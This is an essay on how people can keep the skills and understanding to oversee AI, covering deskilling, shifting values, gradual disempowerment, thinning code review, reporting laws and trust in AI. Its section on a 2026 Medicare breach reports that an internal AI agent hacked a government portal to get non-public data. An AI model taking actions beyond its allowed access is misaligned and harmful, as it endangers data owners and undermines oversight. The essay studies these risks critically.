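Airlines have long had to maintain skills that pilots rarely use because of automation. Fortune (2025) notes earlier evidence that aviation professionals relied too much on automation, at the expense of safety. US rules require airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flying without a reliable airspeed reading. An instructor can simulate a failure that the pilot might never meet in a real aircraft, and can spot any loss of skill before it endangers passengers.

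The Polish centres were already switching off AI detection on some days when their doctors' unaided results fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. At the rates in the 44 trials, hospitals that switched off AI to keep doctors in practice would also find an adenoma in about eight fewer of every 100 patients examined without it. Doctors could practise instead on recorded examinations in which colleagues had already identified the growths. They would learn at once what they had missed, and no patient would be worse off.

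Yao suggests periodic manual practice, AI-free exercises for learning the basics, and rotating staff through jobs reviewing the system's work. Newcomers should see hard cases as well as routine ones. Institutions should also decide in advance what would make them step in. For example, if students' essays improve but the students repeatedly can't defend their choice of sources, teachers should bring back guided practice in judging sources.

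It is hard to make people do exercises without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin had to recruit from a different platform and check screen recordings. People are more likely to do such exercises honestly if they want the skill, as Go players do, or if someone is watching.

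### What many people need and what a few can keep

In Yao's view, residents need to be able to say what they want a flood barrier to protect, follow a plain account of the risks, and challenge that account if it doesn't fit what they see, such as water in their cellars. Not everyone has to master every technical operation, like calculating the load on the barrier. Teachers, doctors, caseworkers and engineers need enough independent judgement to reject a system's recommendation, because otherwise their approval adds nothing.

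A much smaller number of people can keep the most technical skills, such as reading formal statements, interpreting a model's activations or designing a drug trial, but there have to be enough of them to check one another and train successors. They also shouldn't all rely on the same assistant, since they might share its mistakes.

For skills between these extremes, the number of people who need to keep them depends partly on how long others can wait for help. If a hospital can postpone colonoscopies for a week when its AI system fails, it may need only a few doctors who can work well without it. A surgeon can't postpone an operation halfway through, so everyone who operates has to be able to finish without AI. An engineer running the flood barrier during a storm can't wait for help either. The residents have more time to decide what the barrier should protect, but they can't leave that decision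 to a few specialists, who may not want the same things.

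## Could people evaluate a future whose concepts and values differ from their own?

Even residents who knew everything about the flood barrier would have to decide whether saving their houses was worth losing the beach. Similarly, people with an equally complete account of a future society, in words they could follow, might still be unable to say whether it would be good. The concepts they use to state their values might not fit that society, or its members might value different things and think today's standards mistaken.

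### Values stated in outdated concepts

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how a machine could run into this problem. An agent plans using an ontology, a model of the things and states the world can contain, and its goal gives each state a value. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by its programmers as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means. Physicists have defined temperature in quantum terms, so such a crisis can be resolved.

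De Blanc's worked example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc translates each new state back into the old model and gives it the value it would have had there:

U₁(*s*) = U₀(φ(*s*)),

where *s* is a new state, φ the translation, U₀ the old values and U₁ the new ones. If a new state could correspond to several old ones, the agent averages their values. A program searches for the translation that makes the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. It matched the fifth position with the old fourth, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

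If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, its goal would have no obvious translation. That position was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end, but in the longer corridor these are different places. De Blanc's translation matches the new fourth position with the old third, and gives the new third position only about an even chance of corresponding to it. The agent would therefore value the new fourth position at about 1 and the new third at about 0.5, and go to the fourth. But the translation depends only on the structure of the two models, so if the programmers had chosen the third position because it was three steps from a heater on the left, the agent would go to the wrong place.

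### Has anyone died?

People may face a crisis of this kind over death. Suppose a clinic can record everything about a person's body and brain, and later rebuild her from the recording. Ana makes a recording and drowns a week later. The clinic rebuilds her, and the woman who wakes up has all Ana's memories except those of the last week. People can know exactly what happened and still disagree about whether anyone died.

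In an ordinary death, a body stops working for good, a person's experiences end, and her family never sees her again. These things happen together, so people have rarely had to decide which of them makes death bad. Ana's case separates them, and people could extend the old concept in at least three ways:

- Ana died, and a copy has taken her place. Her death was as bad as any other, although her family may be spared their grief.
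- Ana survived and lost a week of memories, as she might have after a blow to the head.
- A week-long branch of Ana's life ended. This was worse than amnesia, because someone who had made new plans that week was frightened and then drowned, but it was better than losing Ana altogether.

The choice between these views can reverse a decision. Suppose a city must choose between two storm barriers. With the first, a storm would drown ten people who have no recordings. With the second, it would drown 1,000 people who have week-old recordings. Each person could otherwise expect to live another 40 years. If every drowning counts as a full death, the second barrier is 100 times worse. If a restored person has lost only a week, people would lose a total of about 19 years of life with the second barrier and 400 with the first, so the first is about 21 times worse.

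More facts about the clinic wouldn't settle this. People could test each view on other cases, such as someone who kills Ana painlessly on the second Monday, knowing that the clinic will restore her. Many people who think she lost only a week in the accident would probably still call this murder. They might then decide that killing is wrong for reasons other than the time the victim loses. Working through such cases would partly mean deciding what to care about, since their old concept of death didn't cover these cases.

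### Choices that change the person who chooses

A society that had used the clinic for a century would probably have settled views about what happened to Ana. But people might have to live there to understand those views, and living there might change what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some personal choices are like this.

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering to make someone a vampire. The person's friends who have accepted are delighted, and say only a vampire can understand how good being one is. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences. A transformative experience is both. Having a child, emigrating or joining the army can be transformative.

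The argument concerns people who choose by imagining what their lives would be like:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, a person gives each outcome a value and weighs it by its probability.
2. If she cares about what her life would be like, she has to know what each outcome would be like.
3. She can't know what a radically new kind of experience would be like until she has had it.
4. The experience may also change the preferences by which she would judge it.
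5. So she can't choose in the usual way.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can be uncertain about values as well as facts. Suppose that, of 100 similar people who had children, 80 valued the outcome at 10 and 20 valued it at −15, on a scale where remaining childless is 0. The average is 5, and a person deciding whether to have children could use that figure without knowing what parenthood is like. Paul accepts that she should consider other people's experience, but thinks it can't tell her what parenthood would be like for her. People who have already changed may also be unreliable judges of the change. Vampires may be happy because their lives are good, or because Dracula's bite distorted their desires. Pettigrew's method deals fairly well with ignorance, but the chooser still has to decide whether to trust the preferences she would end up with.

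She could also decide on other grounds, such as a duty to someone else. Paul's dilemma doesn't arise in that case, because it concerns choices based on what an experience would be like. Paul suggests choosing for the sake of revelation, which means deciding whether one wants to discover the new life and the person one would become. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they learned something they could not have learned otherwise. If they do, that would support Paul's view, though a stronger test would be whether they had mispredicted their later feelings.

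The argument applies only partly to societies. A society may have no experiences of its own, and governments can often judge a policy by how many people it keeps alive or whether people can leave. Societies can also let volunteers try a change first, then compare them with people who haven't. However, the volunteers' reports raise the same question as the vampires' reports.

Choosing for other people makes the problem worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) asks whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have a transformative experience, or to prevent them from having one. A government deciding whether to allow a technology that changes how children think must either cause such an experience or prevent it. Revelation is also a much weaker reason here, because a woman may risk her own future to find out who she will become, but a government would be reckless to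 risk everyone's future for the same reason.

People may never face a single moment when they choose such a future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can change people gradually, through steps such as smiling at someone or having coffee with them that are not transformative on their own. A society could similarly accept small changes for 30 years without ever voting on the combined result.

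### Whose values should count?

People could judge a future by present values, but past generations would have made terrible mistakes if they had fixed their values permanently. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which William MacAskill points out that Aristotle defended slavery, despite being highly intelligent and morally committed. Today's values probably contain a comparable mistake.

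It seems fairer to let the people who will live in a future judge it, since they will know what it is like, but they may have adapted to whatever they were given. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A preference is adaptive in this sense if someone has it because her options are limited. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen cited a health survey in India after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of ill health much less than widowers did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little, so the survey did not show that they were healthier.

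A powerful AI system might satisfy people by giving them good lives or by changing what satisfies them, and they would approve either way. But people also adapt for good reasons. Someone who can no longer walk may come to love things she never had time for, and it would be insulting to tell her that her happiness doesn't count.

One test is to give people the missing option and see whether they want it. If residents say they no longer miss the beach that the flood barrier destroyed, somebody could take them to another beach and ask again. The test would work less well on their grandchildren, who might dislike the beach because they had never been to one. And if the new option is transformative, people who try it may prefer it because it changed them, as in the vampire example.

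### The values people would have on reflection

A third standard is what people would want if they understood more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should extend this reasoning to everyone. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed strongly enough. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent.

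Yudkowsky saw that people might not recognise their own extrapolated wishes. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person who supposedly has it. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. He therefore wanted the AI to require much more agreement before imposing something than before preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thought this would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but might not justify making people fill their lives with them.

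In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) questions whether an ideal self has any authority. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world consists of light bouncing among tiny mirror-like machines, which it says are probably not conscious. It can't explain the appeal to him, but insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or gone wrong.

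Knowing everything may not make the being right, because someone who learned the same facts in a different order might end up with different values. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no false statements and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it, but full information wouldn't settle whether the novel enlightens or brainwashes its readers.

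A person could let her present attitudes decide which kinds of reflection to trust. But those attitudes may conflict, and she would have no way to discover that she had chosen a bad procedure. She could instead ask which procedure her ideal self would choose, but this is circular because she needs a procedure to identify that self. Approving of a procedure afterwards may not show that it was good either, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips may sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

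Carlsmith allows that all reasonable procedures might lead to roughly the same values, and thinks that even partial agreement would be useful. If almost none of his plausible ideal selves wanted to torture cats, he would have good reason to think that torturing cats is a mistake. But he concludes that these ideal selves can only advise him, and that he has to choose which of them to listen to and partly create his own values. If he is right, an AI system can't do people's evaluating for them by calculating what they would ideally want, because they would first have to decide which calculation to accept.

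### Telling progress from drift

People whose values change during a transition will want to know whether they have learned something or just drifted. This is hard to tell from the inside, because even random changes can make history seem to have been approaching their current views. Suppose a society has views on 100 moral questions, and each generation reverses five of them at random. On average, people will agree with their parents on 95 questions, with their ancestors five generations back on about 80, and with those 20 generations back on about 56.

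How a moral change came about is one kind of evidence about whether it was progress. In MacAskill's account, Aristotle thought slavery was necessary for some people to have good things in life. A society that gets those things from machines can show that he was wrong without appealing to its own morality. But in the comments on Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one reader argues that rich people behave better today largely because it has become easier, since they no longer need slaves. The reader adds that people say they oppose cruelty to animals but go on paying for it. Moral change is better evidence of progress when people give up something they still want.

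Carlsmith discusses a related test, which is whether the method of persuasion would have worked equally well for any message. An audience's agreement means little if the speaker could have convinced them of the opposite just as easily. The test isn't perfect, because people would have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and few would call that love brainwashing. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (quoted in *The precipice*, a page of extracts from the book) that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, but that it matters more where people encourage rigorous debate.

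Agreement between people who began with different views is also evidence. MacAskill hopes that very well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on a correct moral view if there is one, and says he would become more doubtful if they did not. They would have to reflect independently, because if they all consulted the same AI system, they might converge on its answers.

MacAskill also suggests watching where people move, since migration is some evidence that the new society is better for the migrants. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* objects that a society can be pleasant because it lives off other societies. A country where nobody raised children might attract many immigrants and still depend on other countries to raise the people who move there.

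None of these tests is conclusive, but they can help distinguish learning from random drift. A society could make them more informative by recording its reasons now and protecting groups who disagree. A change in views would deserve suspicion if almost everyone changed their minds after a new persuasion technology arrived, but equally well-informed people who had never used it did not.

### Postponing the final judgement

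If people can't yet tell progress from drift, they could delay irreversible choices. Ord proposed that humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. *What is existential security* quotes his next two phases, a "long reflection" and then achieving humanity's potential. MacAskill described the long reflection as perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before civilisation commits to any one direction. If civilisation lasts a billion years, those 10,000 years are the same fraction of its history as seven hours of an 80-year life. AI systems could supply arguments, but MacAskill wanted people to keep making the moral judgements, at least at first.

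Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, replies that ordinary choices add up, within decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes would require something like a world government, and people might get so used to a static world that they never ended the reflection. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord calls this a straw man. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and let people take them once they knew the risk was low or unavoidable. This answers the objection about a static world, but somebody would still have to decide which steps were radical and enforce the delay. Values could also drift through many small changes that nobody thought worth stopping.

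*The long reflection as the great stagnation* makes a different objection, that people may reason worse if nothing tests their ideas. Businesses lose money when they misunderstand the world, but a philosophy that flatters its followers can spread without making anything work. The essay assumes that economic growth would stop, which Ord's version of the long reflection doesn't require. But it is right that extra time isn't enough if people use it to compete for status.

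Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, thinks the main problem is flaws in the people doing the reflecting, such as overconfidence, susceptibility to flattery and a tendency to treat morality as a status game. He prefers the name "Long Self-Correction", and doubts that humanity can be secure before it has corrected most of these flaws, because people might end the process early by mistake. Ord regards reflection and self-correction as parts of the same thing but would still deal with current emergencies first.

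The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, argues that preserving a chance to reflect does little by itself to prevent a future full of suffering. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will probably avoid most disasters even without a delay. The greater danger is that such people never get control, and delay helps least in that case.

MacAskill later proposed a more general aim, which he calls "viatopia", in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026). A viatopia is a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society might seek knowledge, peace and low risk of catastrophe without first agreeing on an ideal, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that an education will help. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible and help people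 reflect on their values. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but it might not need to last long, since superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking quickly.

Viatopia avoids the need to design a perfect society in advance. MacAskill has told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. But his formal definition requires a viatopia's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a viatopia must be worth at least 50 on average across its possible futures. To check this, people would have to evaluate those futures, which they had hoped to postpone.

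His provisional list of features is easier to use, though the features can conflict. Institutions that are hard to overturn protect a society from tyrants, but may also prevent it from fixing flaws in those institutions. A society would have to decide how much that protection was worth, and people with different values would answer differently.

### Judgements that need few shared concepts

Some judgements about an unfamiliar society should be easier than others. If its members are in agony, beg for it to stop and can't leave, a visitor has a strong reason to think something is wrong, even without understanding their art or politics. Yudkowsky also trusts this kind of warning more than a recommendation. People can probably identify some terrible futures long before they can choose between two good ones.

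The judgement that suffering is bad is the best candidate for one that still applies when concepts change, but people can dispute whether suffering is present and how much it matters. Carlsmith describes a man who tries to make a robot puppy happy without knowing that it isn't conscious. With an unfamiliar digital mind, people might likewise see feelings that aren't there, or miss feelings that are. Paul says that suffering and hardship can have value, even for someone who would have chosen an easier path. A society that removed all hardship might lose something its members would have wanted, though that hardly justifies forcing agony on anyone.

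Consent lets people accept a change without agreeing on what makes it good. It is less useful when the change affects people not yet born, or when whoever proposes it can also shape people's wishes. Ana's case raises another difficulty. Suppose she agreed on the first Monday that the clinic could restore her, then withdrew her consent on Friday. The clinic restores her by mistake, and the woman who wakes up remembers agreeing and is glad to be alive. People who think Ana survived might count the woman's approval as Ana's, while others would say that the clinic ignored the last wish of someone who had died.

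Reversibility is useful because people may be wrong about everything else. If a city can remove a barrier, its residents don't have to decide permanently what the beach is worth. But a change may alter people's values so that they no longer want to undo it, even if they can. Paul notes that someone can leave a new country or job without undoing how it changed her. A fairer test of reversibility might therefore be whether people with the old values still exist and have enough power to object.

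Keeping a choice open is not always good. Most people today would want to make the return of slavery impossible, even though that means acting on confidence in their own moral views, and Aristotle was also confident when he defended slavery.

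## Who would keep people informed, and at what cost?

People who could still object to a change have to find out about it first. Proof checkers, interpretability tools and AI debates could help them learn a good deal, but somebody has to pay for the checking, publish the results and wait while people read them. Companies and governments often have reasons to skip these steps, and those reasons may get stronger as AI improves.

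### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Companies and governments rely on people's work today, so they have a reason to care what people want.
2. As AI systems do more of that work, and do it better and more cheaply, this reason weakens.
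3. Competition rewards whoever replaces people first, in making decisions as well as in doing the work. A firm whose managers wait until they understand each decision loses customers to one whose managers don't.
4. People who have lost economic weight find it harder to defend their political influence, and people without political influence find it harder to defend their income.

The same process could leave people less informed. A water authority that needs an engineer's signature has to explain its flood barrier to her. If an AI system designs and runs the barrier and nobody has to sign, explaining it clearly becomes an expense, and residents get an explanation only if the law requires it or somebody still needs their votes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the argument, quotes Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that human decision-making might come to look like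 "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

The essay argues that some people would keep a great deal of power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they earn wages, governments can tax that income. Owners and officials could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to act on a warning. The essay therefore predicts that power will end up with a small group of people. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite a technical solution to alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

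But if only a few dozen owners and officials understood what was happening, most people would still be uninformed. Truthful advice might also fail to spread. In a scenario the essay describes, some companies sell truthful AI, but most customers prefer systems that play down the damage, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that those systems are less reliable. An AI system aligned with a ministry could also do exactly what the ministry asks and still not help residents, if the ministry no longer needs them.

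The essay adds that people could deal with such problems as they emerge, since the process is slow. This is less reassuring because people might also lose the ability to notice problems.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that people react to what they believe about a technology and can change its course by doing so, just as depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He is probably right that people will resist, but whether they resist the right things depends partly on how well informed they are.

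### A company that ran short of reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got into the product. Normally a colleague reads each change before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

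| Share of changes | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing in total. For every 100 changes at the start there were about 310 at the end, and the number with a person's written comment rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

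The share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because engineers would probably have undone many changes that immediately broke the product. He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature.

However, engineers undo a change only after somebody notices that it was bad, and faults that emerge slowly may take longer to notice when fewer people read the code. The measure also misses faults that engineers patch without undoing the change, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues therefore say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

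The rate of reversals is an even weaker measure of understanding, since an engineer can undo a change she doesn't understand. Code review is meant to catch defects and to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. A good AI reviewer might catch defects better than a tired person who approves without comment, but it spreads knowledge only if someone reads what it writes.

This was one company, and an unusually enthusiastic user of AI, but reviewers elsewhere have become less attentive too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate on changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent on other changes. Part of the fall could be because changes have become longer. *Level Up! AI-Driven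 Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79 per cent had used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Its interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they have more and more changes to review. So even when a person reviews a change, she may understand it largely through an AI system's account.

The software company's leaders set a target for output and reviewers had to cope with the result, so people came to understand less of the code without anyone having to decide that they should. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well, deciding in advance which changes can go in without a person's approval, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

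### The Medicare breach

The company's engineers could at least open the code if they wanted to. People outside an AI company usually depend on what it tells them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages:

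- **19 June:** An internal agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review that covered billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
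- **11 September:** The agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
- **19 September:** The news reached the prime minister's office, nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay, as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

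This breach was simple enough for people to understand, and OpenAI's email described what the agent had done in a few plain sentences. But the evidence lay among billions of other runs for almost two months, and OpenAI then knew about the breach for another month before the Australian government did.

Citizens also depend on what their government discloses. The emails and messages became public in November because a senator asked for them. The government commissioned a rapid review of the incident and accepted all 18 recommendations, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings.

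### Reports and examiners

One of those recommendations is for the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". According to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), Australia expects to legislate in early 2027. The law would create an AI safety regulator, require companies to report incidents quickly and make independent evaluations of models compulsory. A California law passed in 2025 already gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But it defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach might not have counted.

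A reporting deadline usually starts when a company discovers an incident. A company that searches its records less thoroughly will discover fewer incidents, and heavy penalties could discourage it from looking. A useful law would therefore have to require companies to search as well as report, and searching billions of runs would be expensive. Regulators would also need staff to read the reports. If 20 developers each filed 50 reports a week and each report took two hours to assess, a regulator would need 50 full-time staff just to assess them.

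Outside examiners could look for problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to mention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a public product. A White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

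Good examiners are scarce because developers want to hire the same people. Every outsider with access to an unreleased model creates another opportunity for theft. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it. Government evaluators would avoid that conflict of interest, but taxpayers would have to pay them enough to keep them.

Developers also try to influence the rules. OpenAI's leaders have called for standards that keep people in control of the future, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Lawmakers need advice from developers, who know the most about their systems, but they also need people who can tell when that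 advice is self-serving.

### AI tools for public reasoning

Examiners' reports will be of little use to residents who can't understand them. AI systems could help if someone built them for this. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google propose some requirements for such systems. They want technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests.

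For the flood barrier, a tool of this kind might set out the main options, link every figure to the survey it came from, and state what evidence would change its recommendation. Residents could then have another company's system look for omissions. In *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a future with superintelligent AI, an assistant called Bob spends the night preparing demonstrations for Alice, who runs the company that made him. AI systems from a different company question him about his plans, and he tests the demonstrations on another person before Alice sees them.

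Such tools might cost little to run compared with a barrier, but a company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to please its users, and an honest account of the risks may not please them. Public funding would reduce that pressure but create a different one, because the government would be paying for the tool that explains the government's decisions. Several independent providers would help, but they would sometimes disagree, and residents would have to take time to work out why.

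### Paying for time

Even a good explanation takes time to absorb. The SAFE AI Act would let a US government body require AI companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim reads this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that no vote was in sight, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

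The software company's figures give a rough idea of how much such limits might reduce output. Suppose the company had accepted few enough changes for its reviewers to keep commenting on 39 per cent of them, and the reviewers had commented on as many changes as they actually did. Its volume would then have grown about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. To keep the old standard, the company would have had to give up nearly half its final output or do almost twice as much reviewing. For a society, such limits would also delay new medicines. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 5,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented.

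A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals. A limit that binds all of them removes this disadvantage, which weakens the third step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But an American law would not bind developers in China, and a government that fears falling behind may not enforce the limit at home. The SAFE AI Act is also slow, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The time horizons that METR measures would grow 32-fold in that time if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

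Extra time helps only if people use it to learn. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes auditing how well people understand automated AI research. For example, an examiner could randomly pick 50 recent changes to a company's training code and ask the staff responsible what each one does and what would happen without it. The company could go faster whenever its staff did well. This kind of limit would be harder to administer than a fixed delay, but it would give companies a reason to invest in explanations.

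### Handing over on trust

The opposing view is that people don't need to understand all this. Marchal and colleagues cite the philosopher John Hardwig's point that everyone depends on experts, because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. On this view, people who insist on staying in charge would be like a ten-year-old making big decisions. This is a serious argument. If an AI system really could run the flood barrier better than any engineer, people might drown because the engineer insisted on understanding the AI's instructions first.

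*What Success Might Look Like* tries to combine trust with control. Alice can't follow her company's research, but Bob tells her how it will affect things she does understand. People can also change the AI systems' goals and values at any time. But according to the essay, no person could catch a superintelligent system that set out to deceive them, so Alice has to rely on other AI systems to do that.

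Marchal and colleagues argue that an AI system deserves trust as a source of knowledge if it has demonstrated its competence, its claims are open to being proved wrong, and it behaves with intellectual virtue. A patient has similar grounds for trusting a surgeon. The patient can't judge the operation, but relies on other surgeons who can, and on a medical board that can stop a bad surgeon from practising. If AI systems outthink every person, other AI systems may have to do this checking. They would need to be different enough to catch one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues show, using panels of identical models, how easily a mistaken majority can win over the rest.

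A good record is evidence of competence only on the kind of question that someone has checked. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 housing claims a year, and inspectors rework 100 of them by hand, choosing them at random after it has decided. If 5 per cent of its decisions were wrong, the inspectors would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding no mistakes among the 100. So if they found none, people could trust the system with the other 9,900 claims without reading them. But this works only while inspectors can tell a right decision from a wrong one. An excellent record on housing claims would be little evidence for whether to follow the system's advice about the next century.

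Trust also gives people less than understanding does. A resident who trusts the system that runs the barrier may have good reason to believe the barrier will hold. If she understood the barrier, she could also work out what would happen if the surge came from another direction, or notice that an instruction made no sense. And if someone tampers with the system, she may stay just as confident even though she no longer has good reason to be.

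People can find it hard to tell which of the two they have. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) warn that fluent answers can produce "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". They point out that a search engine gives people a list of documents to compare, while a chatbot gives one finished answer. They also claim that language models only continue text plausibly and don't represent the world, which is hard to reconcile with what researchers have since found inside the models. But their warning would apply to a fluent answer from any source.

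People might still decide that they needn't stay in charge for ever, as parents eventually stop deciding for their children. But parents usually have years to see how a child handles small decisions before she makes large ones. A city could similarly let an AI system run the barrier for several winters while engineers kept the manual controls and practised using them. If the system did well, the city would have good evidence that the system could keep the water out, but very little about whether it should decide what happens to the beach.
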